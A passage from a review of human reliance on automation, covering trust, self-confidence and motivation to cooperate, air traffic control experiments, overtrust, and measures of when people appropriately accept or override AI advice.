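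Another defence of the rule is that the ratings are too coarse. The difference between two ratings contains the errors of both, and is less reliable than either if the ratings tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that 80% of the variation in each rating is real and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The reliability of the difference is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the variance that the difference explained in Patton's third experiment from 10% to about 17%, so measurement error weakens the results but doesn't account for most of the unexplained variance. Patton also avoided subtraction by asking people directly whether they or the automation was better at the task. Their answers predicted use slightly worse than the difference did, with a correlation of 0.24.

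The timing of ratings is probably a bigger problem than their precision. In Patton's experiments, people rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so the choice may have shaped the ratings. In the penguin game, trust ratings were 29 points higher after rounds with the assistance on than after rounds without it, even allowing for how the round had gone. Some of that difference must reflect people's reasons for choosing the assistance, but some may come from using it. Ratings taken during the work would help to separate the two. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) takes this approach, examining how drivers' trust in the vehicle's automation relates to their self-confidence from moment to moment. However, it examines their confidence in monitoring the automation, while the original rule is about confidence in doing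 the task themselves. Drivers may be sure of their driving and still doubt that they can watch a machine drive for an hour.

The most promising defence of the rule is to keep its comparison of trust with self-confidence and add factors it omits, such as reluctance to switch and workload. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites a proposal that operators prefer manual control but are also reluctant to switch, so they intervene only when their distrust is strong enough to overcome that reluctance. Gao and Lee's simulations support this, since their model fitted the data far worse without a threshold for switching. Evidence for adding workload comes from Patton's third experiment, where the number of ships mattered independently of self-confidence, and from the aviators who accepted more prompts when they were busy.

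Adding workload and the effort of switching to the rule helps more in some settings than in others. The effort of switching can explain why an operator in a plant stays with a failing pump, but it can hardly explain choices in a game where changing mode took one click between rounds. Workload explains more of the laboratory results, though the warehouse experiment suggests that extra work on a different task may not be enough to affect the choice. Each addition also makes the rule easier to fit to any result after the fact. To test the expanded rule, researchers would have to fit the weights for workload and switching to one group of operators, then check whether they predict what another group does.

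## What motivation to cooperate adds

An operator can believe that a machine is better at a task and still do the task by hand. Suppose the operator of the pasteurisation plant rates their trust in the pump controller at 9 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 7. The shift is busy enough that they could use help, and switching takes one click. Trust, self-confidence, workload and the effort of switching all favour automatic control, but the operator runs the pump by hand all morning, perhaps because they like making the decisions or because they will have to explain any spoiled batch.

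Motivation to cooperate is the operator's willingness to share the task with the machine and make the effort that sharing takes. It concerns what the operator wants, whereas trust and self-confidence concern how well the machine and the operator will do the task. It is the least settled of the three factors. Researchers have no standard scale for it and disagree on what it includes, and some of the best evidence comes from experiments that did not involve automation.

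Motivation can also lead people to share a task with a partner they do not particularly trust. Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018), in *Delegation of a task to a partner*, had students steer a circle along a winding line on a screen. The students could hand the steering to a partner and take it back at any time. Half believed the partner was an automated system and half believed it was another student in the room, but it was always the same program. The abilities of the student and the partner changed every 40 seconds, on a scale from 30 to 70, so which of them was better varied during the task.

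Among students who thought their partner was automated, those who trusted it more also handed over more of the steering (a correlation of 0.52). Among those who thought their partner was human, the correlation was only 0.14 and not significant. The curves that Maehigashi and colleagues fitted to the results give the following shares of time under the partner's control.

| Abilities | Partner believed to be automated | Partner believed to be human |
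| --- | --- | --- |
| Student 60, partner 40 | 23% | 38% |
| Student 40, partner 60 | 62% | 64% |

When the students were better than their partner, they gave the partner considerably more of the work if they thought it was a classmate rather than a machine. This belief made little difference when the partner was better. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people can cooperate without trust, for example because they want to do what their partner would like. If so, people do this less for machines, so trust has more influence on how much work they give a machine.

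The evidence for a difference in the role of trust is weak, though. With 20 students in each group, correlations of 0.52 and 0.14 could easily differ by chance. The screen also labelled the two modes "Manual" and "Auto" for one group but "Leader" and "Follower" for the other, and some students may have felt awkward about leading all the time.

Some researchers treat willingness as part of what makes a team member trustworthy. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) propose that designers of human-machine teams should consider each member's competence and willingness, as well as external factors such as whether the rules permit them to do the task. They argue that willingness is not a fixed trait but depends on the task and the role. For example, someone may prefer to carry a light object alone but welcome a robot's help with a heavy one. This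 is a sensible point, but the framework was tested only through discussions with nine people, which can't show whether it predicts behaviour.

A companion paper, *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (2024), considers how a machine could judge whether its human teammate is willing to do a task. A machine that assesses only ability may assign people work they will neglect or refuse. The paper suggests inferring willingness from people's preferences and the effort a task takes. It reports no results, but outlines an experiment in which software takes on the search-and-rescue jobs its human partner likes least.

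### What cooperation requires

The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc set two minimum conditions for cooperation. First, each agent must pursue goals and be able to interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each must try to manage the interference to make the other's work or their common task easier. In *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (2009), Debernard, Guiost and colleagues used these conditions as the basis for their work on air traffic control.

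In the pasteurisation plant, for example, an operator may turn up the heater while the automatic controller is increasing the flow of cold milk. Each affects the result the other is meant to produce, which meets Hoc's first condition. If the operator checks what the controller is doing before changing the heat, the operator is also managing the interference. Two operators whose pumps never affect each other are not cooperating in this sense, even if they are on good terms.

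Hoc added that the two agents may meet these conditions unequally. A simple controller can't detect that the operator is struggling with the heater and adjust the flow to help, so the operator has to do all the adapting.

In 1998, Millot and Lemoine distinguished know-how, the ability to do the task alone, from know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to manage interference and to do one's own part in a way that makes the other agent's part easier. An operator might be excellent at running a pump but bad at running a heater while a controller changes the flow. Ratings of self-confidence usually cover only know-how, so they can miss an operator's doubts about working with the machine. Motivation is separate from both abilities, since someone who knows how to cooperate may not think it worth the trouble.

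Debernard and colleagues write that agents can settle a disagreement by negotiation, by acceptance, where one accepts the other's view, or by imposition, where one imposes its own. Negotiation takes the most thought and talk, so people tend to avoid it when they are busy. In an experiment with six teams of professional air traffic controllers and no automated assistant, two controllers in each team had to resolve traffic conflicts that involved aircraft belonging to both. They settled 58% of their disagreements by imposition, 23% by negotiation and 19% by acceptance, and they negotiated mainly about strategy.

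These people shared a profession and could explain a plan in a few words. The software of the time needed every point spelled out and could hardly negotiate, so an operator who disagreed with it had to give in or take over.

Sharing information early can reduce the effort that cooperation takes. In one of the teams, the controllers told each other about problems well in advance and had very few disagreements. Another team said little at first and then had to sort out its differences when the aircraft were already close to conflict. Two teams are too few to establish that early sharing makes cooperation easier, but it seems plausible.

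Refusing to cooperate with automation can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running a pump by hand takes ten minutes of attention an hour. An automatic controller does the job slightly better, but the operator spends five minutes an hour checking it and another seven adjusting the heater to suit it. An operator who keeps the pump on manual may trust the controller completely but prefer ten minutes of work to twelve.

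### Air traffic controllers and automated assistants

Researchers at the University of Valenciennes began testing these ideas on air traffic control around 1990. Two controllers usually manage each sector of airspace. The planning controller looks ahead for problems and coordinates with neighbouring sectors, while the radar controller gives aircraft the instructions that keep them apart. In the SPECTRA experiments, the controllers could pass some of this work to a program called SAINTEX. The program could handle only simple conflicts between two aircraft, but it carried out every step, from detecting the conflict to sending the instructions.

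One of these experiments compared three conditions. In the first, the controllers worked without SAINTEX. In the second, they chose which conflicts to give it. In the third, SAINTEX proposed which conflicts it should take, and the planning controller could change the allocation. With more assistance, controllers planned further ahead and found it easier to work with each other. Debernard and colleagues report that sharing conflicts this way seemed to improve traffic control and reduce the overall workload.

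Even so, the controllers wanted to stay in control and be able to take back conflicts they had already given to SAINTEX. Debernard and colleagues attribute this to limited trust. The controllers may also have been reluctant because SAINTEX followed its own strategy. A radar controller might see a third aircraft as part of a conflict that SAINTEX treated as involving only two. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues (2008) report in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control* that such clashes hampered the controllers. A controller could trust SAINTEX to separate its two aircraft and still not want to rearrange the rest of the sector around its solution. It is hard to say how much of the controllers' reluctance was distrust and how much was unwillingness to accommodate the program.

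The next project, AMANDA, tried to remove the clash by having the tool follow the controller's strategy. The controller defined a problem by choosing the aircraft involved, then entered a directive such as turning one aircraft behind another. A program called STAR calculated the exact trajectory and could also send the instructions if the controller delegated that step. If the new trajectory conflicted with a third aircraft, STAR added that aircraft to the problem as a warning. The controller could then change the directive or have STAR ignore an aircraft and handle it personally.

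The controllers and STAR did all this on a common work space, a screen where they could access and change the problems, strategies and solutions. It was meant to give them a shared picture of the traffic, so that disagreements would show up early and the controllers could deal with them by editing the plan. Guiost and colleagues wanted STAR to become part of the team rather than replace its members.

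Three pairs of professional controllers tried the system with twice the usual traffic, under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chose the strategy | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared screen, STAR off | The controllers, who also worked out the solutions | Lowest fuel use in 66% of cases, but only by 1–2% |
| Planning controller directs STAR | The planning controller; the radar controller accepted, changed or refused STAR's solution | Workload not significantly different from working without STAR |
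| Radar controller directs STAR | The radar controller, who also decided what to delegate | Workload significantly higher than without STAR |

Guiost and colleagues say that delegation and sharing information reduced workload. The comparisons in the table do not support this, since workload ratings with STAR were either higher than those without it or not statistically different. Six controllers are too few to rule out a benefit, and Debernard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not get reliable statistics. Guiost and colleagues also report that the conflict alert, which warns of a dangerous approach, never went off despite the doubled traffic. That is encouraging, but the controllers had the common work space in every arrangement, so STAR may not be the reason.

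The controllers were willing to use STAR, but seldom for the whole job. When it was available, they entered a strategy or a timed instruction for 75% of the problems on the screen. They delegated 63% of those to STAR, but only 24% of the delegated problems completely. Out of every 100 problems, they therefore delegated about 47 at least in part and 11 in full. Often a controller let STAR turn an aircraft away from a conflict, then sent it back to its route themselves. STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, twice the standard minimum, so the controllers could safely send them back sooner than STAR would.

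These controllers were taking back a step that they could do better, though a record of their overrides would make them look distrustful or uncooperative. AMANDA seems to have removed one reason for refusing help, because controllers no longer had to work around the tool's strategy. It also seems to have introduced a new one, because they had to enter their own strategy through an interface that they found awkward and that took more steps than they wanted.

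### Drivers who used cruise control much or little

Drivers have a similar choice with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep a distance from the car ahead. If that car brakes suddenly, the system may not brake hard enough, and the driver has to take over. In *The role of intervening variables in driver–ACC cooperation*, Rajaonah, Tricot and colleagues (2008) studied this as cooperation in Hoc's sense. They had 42 people drive in a simulator, then divided them into 26 who had used the system a lot and 16 who had used it little.

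Drivers who used the system a lot seemed to cooperate with it more, while those who used it little tended to perceive more risk and a higher workload. Rajaonah and colleagues distinguish trust in the device from trust in the cooperation. The latter is the expectation that working with the device will go well and bring benefits such as less stress, which makes it close to motivation to cooperate. A driver may be sure that the system will keep its distance but expect watching it for an hour to be more tiring than driving.

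The results do not establish whether drivers avoided the system because it seemed like hard work. The drivers filled in the questionnaire after the drive, and those who had used the system little had also had little practice with it, which may be why it seemed like hard work to them.

### Saving effort

People rely on automation partly to save themselves effort, and they are more tempted to do so when they think their own contribution will make little difference to the result. In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues included effort in a framework of automation use, alongside trust and the mental shortcuts people take when a machine offers an answer.

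Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what and when a partner is doing well. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) looked for it in teams of one person and one robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student inspected and for how long.

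Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but the last 80 contained five defects that the robot had missed. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while those working with the robot found 3.3.

The students with the robot did not seem to be slacking. They uncovered about as much of each board as the others and took about as long. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility for the task similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. If that is right, neither records of behaviour nor people's own reports will reliably detect this kind of loafing.

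Another possible explanation is that students with the robot had learned not to expect unmarked defects. They had gone through 240 pictures that contained none, while students working alone had been finding defects throughout. People often miss things they have learned not to expect, even when they are trying hard. The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-sided test, so the result counts as significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction.

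Even if the students with the robot were loafing, they probably caught more defects than they would have alone. In the last 80 pictures, the robot correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects. If the students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the rest, the team caught about 22, whereas people working alone caught about 19 in a typical set. Any loafing meant that the second inspection added less than it should have.

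The desire to save effort makes people more willing to hand a task over and then ignore it, but less willing to do anything that takes attention, such as monitoring the machine or entering a strategy. An operator may therefore be eager to delegate but unwilling to cooperate in Hoc's sense.

### Keeping the decision

People may also want to keep a task because they value deciding for themselves, and economists have measured how much they will pay to do so. Bartling, Fehr and Herz developed an early method in 2014, using a long laboratory experiment in which people chose projects that affected both themselves and others. They found that people valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. Other researchers later refined this work in France and Japan, and neither a wish for power nor a wish for independence seemed to explain the result.

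In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants also estimated their own and their partner's chances. Based on these estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

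Overconfidence cannot account for this gap, because Owens and colleagues compared each person's bets with that person's own estimates. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants bet on themselves 20% more often than people with accurate beliefs would have if they wanted only to maximise their earnings. Overconfidence explained some of that excess, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control. With automation, too, some people who seem overconfident may judge their own ability accurately but prefer to do the task themselves. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) repeated the experiment with a different kind of task and again found that people preferred to rely on their own solution.

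A preference this strong would matter in a control room. If an operator knew they got 80% of decisions right and would give up 8% of their expected success to keep control, they would hand over the task only to a machine that was right more than 87% of the time (0.80 / 0.92). If they would give up 15%, the machine would have to be right more than 94% of the time (0.80 / 0.85).

However, the partner in Owens's experiment was a person, and people may feel differently about giving up control to a machine. In the experiments reported in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023), people would, on average, pay to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to another person. When the alternative was a coin toss, that amount fell by half, although 46.7% of people would still pay something. A machine that reasons about the task is not much like either a stranger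 or a coin, so people could be willing to pay more or less than this to keep a decision from a machine.

Not everyone wants control. In the main experiments, 53.8% of people would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. The last group might welcome automation even if it performed no better than they did. Research on automation likewise finds that some operators lean towards manual control and others towards automatic.

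### Responsibility for the outcome

An operator who has to answer for the result may be reluctant to let a machine produce it. In the SPECTRA experiment, the more the controllers felt responsible for allocating the conflicts, the more they criticised how SAINTEX handled them. Perhaps they examined its work more closely because they had chosen to use it. Having to decide what to delegate may also have made them irritable.

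Responsibility can have the opposite effect if the operator expects the machine to be blamed. One worker Zuboff interviewed thought the computer was responsible if you followed its instructions. For someone with that view, following the machine is personally safer than overriding it, even when the machine is probably wrong. Some people who paid to avoid a choice in Freundt and colleagues' experiments may have had a similar reason, though the choice affected only their own earnings and they were not accountable to anyone.

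Feeling responsible does not seem to be enough to keep people attentive. In Cymek and colleagues' study, students felt responsible for the inspection whether or not they had a robot, but those with the robot still missed more defects. A better test would vary who has to answer for a mistake while keeping the machine, the task and the pay the same. If operators relied on the machine more when the manufacturer took the blame than when they took it themselves, and their ratings of trust and self-confidence did not change, responsibility would clearly have an effect of its own.

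### Whether working with AI reduces interest in the task

Motivation may change as people use a machine. AI systems can now do much of the interesting part of a job in addition to the routine part, and an operator left only to check the output may stop caring about the work.

The evidence so far concerns satisfaction and well-being more than interest in the task itself. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares ways of dividing creative work between writers and AI. Several saved time, but giving writers a passive role in the early creative stages could reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the work. Strong writers may suffer most when the AI takes over the creative part, perhaps because they have more to contribute and to lose. The most capable operators may therefore be the least willing to share a task in this way.

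*Too much, too little, or just right?* reports two experiments on eudaimonic well-being, the sense that what one is doing is meaningful and helps one to grow. People reported more of it when they shared control with an AI than when either they or the AI did most of the work. The analysis suggests that this was partly because sharing control affected how autonomous people felt and how dependent they felt on the AI, though this kind of analysis cannot establish that those feelings caused the difference. The result suggests that people don't simply want as much control as possible.

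The closest evidence on motivation may be the fractions experiment described earlier, in which people who lost access to an AI assistant skipped more problems than people who had never had one. They may have lost interest in the task, or found it harder or more tedious than working with the AI. If AI reduces people's interest in doing a task by hand, they will rely on it more, but they may not be any more willing to supervise it or work with it. Asking people only whether they want to use the AI would not show whether they have this willingness.

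### Whether motivation is only a name for what is left over

A sceptic could argue that motivation to cooperate explains nothing, because researchers use the term for whatever trust and self-confidence fail to predict about who uses a machine. If two operators both rate their trust at 8 and their self-confidence at 7, but only one uses the machine, saying that the other lacks motivation only restates that they didn't use it. That operator may instead have given careless ratings, had a lighter workload or noticed a fault.

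Freundt and colleagues raise the same problem in economics. Researchers have often cited a taste for autonomy to explain differences that other causes do not, such as some of those in the earnings of self-employed people. But mismeasured or unmeasured causes would also leave such differences unexplained. This problem is serious for research on automation because ratings of trust and self-confidence contain a good deal of error.

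Much of the evidence on motivation to cooperate is open to this objection. Cymek and colleagues inferred a loss of mental effort from missed defects after their direct measures of effort had shown no difference. The bias term in Lee and Moray's equation is also estimated from behaviour, but Lee found that it corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so it is somewhat more than an unexplained remainder. The experiments on control provide stronger evidence because they measured the preference for control directly, but they did not involve machines.

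Freundt and colleagues' method avoids relying on a remainder. They first had each person make ten choices between two lotteries. One always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers varied to find the amount that made the two lotteries equally attractive to that person. Someone who cared only about the average payout would find them equally attractive when the larger prize was 2,100 points, because both lotteries would then average 1,350.

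In the second step, the researchers measured how much each person would pay to choose between two equally attractive lotteries instead of having someone else choose. A person who cared only about the payout would pay nothing. On average, choosing for oneself accounted for 5.2% of the total value people got from the decision. The figure was 5.3% among the 49% of people whose choices were highly consistent, so careless answers are unlikely to have produced it.

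To adapt this method to a plant, researchers could ask an operator to estimate the chance of a good batch under manual and automatic control, then set the payment for each so that the operator expects to earn the same either way. If the estimates are honest and the operator would still pay to run the pump by hand, neither trust nor self-confidence could be the reason.

This payment would still combine several motives, because running a pump takes more effort than picking a lottery. One version of the experiment could require the operator to watch the pump equally closely in both modes, to remove most of the difference in effort. Another could keep secret who had run the batch, to reduce concern about blame. Comparing the payments across versions would show how much each motive contributed. The measure would also have to predict what the same operators did later on a different task better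 than their trust, self-confidence and workload did.

A questionnaire would be quicker, but it might measure something else. Freundt and colleagues found that how much people would pay to choose for themselves was unrelated to their scores on established questionnaires about autonomy and control. A single score for motivation could also mislead, because the motives can conflict. An operator who strongly wants both to save effort and to keep control might get the same middling score as one who cares about neither, but the first would probably respond much more strongly to a change in the effort needed to use the machine.

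## When relying or overriding is the right choice

An operator may run a pump by hand out of distrust, pride or a wish to stay in practice, but the motive does not determine whether this is the right choice. Trust is calibrated when the operator's belief about how well the machine performs matches its average performance. Reliance is appropriate when the operator relies on the machine in the cases it gets right and overrides it in the cases it gets wrong. An operator with calibrated trust can still make many wrong choices about when to rely on the machine.

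An officer on the Royal Majesty who judged the GPS receiver to be 99% reliable would have been about right, given the receiver's long record, but that figure would not have helped him decide what to do when the expected buoy failed to appear.

How much an operator can gain by deciding case by case whether to rely on a machine depends on the kind of errors the machine makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people might learn, from random errors, which nobody can detect. If all the errors are random, the operator should always rely on either the machine or their own judgment, whichever is better on average, and calibrated beliefs are enough to make that choice. If some are systematic, an operator who learns the pattern can do better than either the operator or the machine would alone.

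### Types of overtrust

Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, defines a machine's trustworthiness as its chance of success in each situation it was designed for, weighted by how often that situation occurs:

Trustworthiness = Σ P(success in situation i) × P(situation i)

Itoh's example is an adaptive cruise control that can brake at up to 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Gentle braking is enough in 50% of situations and moderate braking in 30%, and the system always provides both. The remaining 20% need hard braking, which fails one time in ten. Trustworthiness is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

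Drivers can trust such a system too much in three ways. They may overestimate how reliably it works in situations it was designed for, for example by assuming that hard braking always works. They may expect it to work in situations beyond its limits, such as when the car in front brakes at 0.35 g. Or they may misunderstand its purpose and expect it to stop for a stationary car, which many such systems ignore.

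Knowing the correct average does not prevent any of these mistakes. A driver who believes the system works 98% of the time is right overall but too optimistic about hard braking, where it works only 90% of the time. The other two mistakes concern situations that the 98% figure does not cover.

Itoh tested this with 12 drivers in a simulator over four days. The cruise control never malfunctioned, so a driver would have been right to consider it 100% reliable at the job it was designed for. Itoh told the drivers that its braking had a limit, but not what the limit was or how the system behaved towards stationary objects. In 84 trials where the car ahead braked at 0.35 g, three drivers crashed. A fourth hit stationary traffic that came into view when the car ahead changed lanes. All four were alert and looking at the road. The fourth said afterwards that they had expected the system to slow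 the car somewhat.

Itoh's explanation is a "ripple effect", in which a system's success in easy situations raises people's expectations of it in harder ones. Drivers who braked late when the car ahead slowed at 0.2 g, which the system could handle, also tended to brake late the next time it slowed at 0.35 g (a correlation of 0.54). Itoh points out that this inference makes sense for a human subordinate, who may learn to handle harder tasks, but not for a machine with fixed limits. Four crashes are weak evidence for a theory, and the simulated system gave no warning when it reached maximum braking, whereas real systems may.

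### One hundred cases

Suppose a machine and an operator each check the same 100 circuit boards for faults. The machine judges 85 boards correctly and the operator 80, and their errors are independent.

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right | 68 | 17 |
| Machine wrong | 12 | 3 |

They disagree about 29 boards. On the three that both get wrong they agree, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and nothing prompts the operator to look again. If the operator overrides the machine on x of the 17 boards where only the machine is right and y of the 12 where only the operator is right, the number of correct final answers is

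85 − x + y

An operator who never overrides gets 85 right. One who overrides half of all disagreements gets only 85 − 8.5 + 6 = 82.5, even if they know both accuracy figures exactly. One who overrides only when they are right would get 97. Overriding improves the score only if more than half of the overrides are right, and the operator is right in only 12 of the 29 disagreements, or 41%. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the machine is wrong in 41% of these cases compared with 15% overall, but it isn't enough on its own to justify an override.

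Judging the operator against the 97 cases where either the operator or the machine was right would be unfair. An operator who always defers will go along with the machine in the 12 cases where only the operator was right, and a case-by-case score counts all 12 as overreliance. But if the operator has only the two answers to go on, deferring is always more likely to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, the best result a person could reach using the information in both sets of answers. Here, with no other clues, that is 85.

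Operators usually have other clues, such as how sure they are about a particular board. Suppose they override only when they are very sure, and so override 8 of the 12 and 3 of the 17. They then get 90 right, more than either they or the automation would alone.

There is also a limit on how many overrides can be worthwhile. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the range of accuracy possible for any given number of overrides. The machine in the example is wrong about only 15 boards, so an operator who overrides it more than 30 times must be wrong in over half of those overrides and will end up below 85. They also show that people who can't tell right advice from wrong can't expect to beat the machine by overriding it.

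The threshold of one half applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as scrapping a good board, changing the machine's "no fault" to "fault" is worthwhile whenever the operator is right more than one time in eleven. An operator who is right in 41% of such disagreements should override every one of them. Changing "fault" to "no fault" is worthwhile only if the operator is right more than ten times in eleven. An inspector who seems to override too often may be taking this difference into account.

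### Two rates of good reliance

A single accuracy score does not show whether an operator overrides too often or too rarely. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both can be measured only if the operator answers before seeing the machine's answer.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switched to the machine's answer, out of those where the operator was wrong at first and the machine was right. In the example, this is (17 − x) / 17. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator kept their own answer, out of those where the operator was right at first and the machine was wrong. In the example, this is y / 12.

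| What the operator does | Correct switching | Correct self-reliance | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never overrides | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Overrides every disagreement | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Overrides half of disagreements | 50% | 50% | 82.5 |
| Overrides only when very sure | 82% | 67% | 90 |
| Selects perfectly | 100% | 100% | 97 |

The number of right answers is 68 + 17 × correct switching + 12 × correct self-reliance. Raising correct switching by ten percentage points adds 1.7 right answers, while the same increase in correct self-reliance adds 1.2. When the machine is more accurate than the person, a change that only makes people more compliant can therefore raise accuracy without improving their judgement.

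These rates depend on a person's first answer, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real jobs people see the machine's advice at the same time as the case, so there is no first answer to record. Asking people for a first answer may also make them cling to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds three main approaches in use and little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

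### How people do with an aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people almost everything they needed to rely on an aid well. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or orange, sometimes with an aid. The researchers told them the aid was right 93% of the time. Participants also practised with and without it, and learned after every image whether they had been right.

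People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid (converted from the reported error rates). They would have been right more often if they had copied the aid every time. Ideally combining the aid's evidence with their own would have raised their accuracy to roughly 96%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several strategies. The coin-flip model settles every disagreement at random, which is equivalent to the operator above overriding half of them. People did better than this but worse than the "best decides" strategy of always deferring to the more accurate party. Their accuracy was closest to that of someone who defers to the aid in 93% of disagreements, a rate equal to the aid's reliability. On the 100 circuit boards, an operator who deferred in 85% of disagreements would get 84.25 right, slightly fewer than by never overriding.

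But people do not seem to have followed that strategy, because their pattern of answers did not fit it. Bartlett and McCarley think people more likely adjusted their standard of evidence too little. When the aid judged an image to be orange, they needed less orange than usual to agree, but still more than they should have. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people were similarly inefficient at using an aid to compare faces.

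Overriding too often does more harm as machines improve. In an experiment reported in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people fell furthest short of the best possible results when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) likewise found that people deciding whether to close a school for snow tended to rely too little on a highly reliable forecast. In the circuit board example, if the machine's accuracy rises to 95% and the operator's stays at 80%, the operator is right in only 4 of 23 disagreements. Overriding half of them then loses a net 7.5 right answers instead of 2.5.

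Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The average hides a large difference:

| Who was better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
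| --- | --- |
| The person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| The AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was right on 73% of hotel reviews and people on 55%, and together they were right on 69%. For pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. Habitually favouring their own answers would also do such people less harm, but that habit alone could not make them more accurate with the AI than without it, so people in the bird task must have chosen well in at least some cases.

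These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, and the results are very similar. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The second figure is less certain, since only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems in it are probably weaker than current ones. If AI improves and people keep overriding it at the same rate, the shortfall should grow.

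Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where participants have little experience and little to lose. But In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern among professionals. In both real-world studies and simulations, radiologists working with AI made worse diagnoses than the AI would have made alone. Expert baggage screeners often did no better than novices in this respect. Professionals may know things about a patient that the AI does not, which should make their overrides more valuable, but this advantage evidently wasn't enough for them to match the AI alone.

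### Which remedies work

A remedy can raise accuracy without making people any better at spotting errors. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a machine is right in 70 of 100 cases, and people who follow half its advice at random get 50 right. One explanation leads them to follow only 30 pieces of advice, all of them correct, and they get 60 right. Another leads them to follow 90 pieces, and they also get 60 right, even though all 10 of their overrides reject correct advice. It is therefore useful to check whether each remedy leads people to reject more wrong advice or only to accept more advice of every kind.

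Showing people the machine's confidence has, on average, done little to help. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid rated the strength of its evidence, and people did no better than in the experiment where it gave only an answer. They could have done better with a simple rule, such as overriding the aid only when its rating was low. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2024 that showing confidence made no significant difference across experiments.

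*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) suggests a reason. In this experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The system also told some students whether it was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

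Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite, so low confidence alone was not a good reason to reject it. McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of pilots and icing found that confidence information helped. But the system's low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who rejected all of it would have been right 75% of the time. Confidence displays may therefore be most useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong, or when operators have a better alternative of their own.

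Explanations have a clearer effect, but mostly on acceptance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. This raised correct switching from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference that was only just statistically significant, while correct self-reliance stayed at around 70%. That looks like better judgement, but the final answers of people with explanations were right 56.3% of the time, not significantly more often than their answers alone had been. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was right about only half of them, so people who rarely switched were not obviously making a mistake.

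In the vehicle experiment, a more transparent display showed how the system had scored each option and which conditions it had considered, so students could see when it had overlooked something such as rain. With this display, they accepted more correct advice, decided faster and felt less busy, but did not reject more of the wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same with natural-language explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but did not help people override wrong advice, which they did about 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

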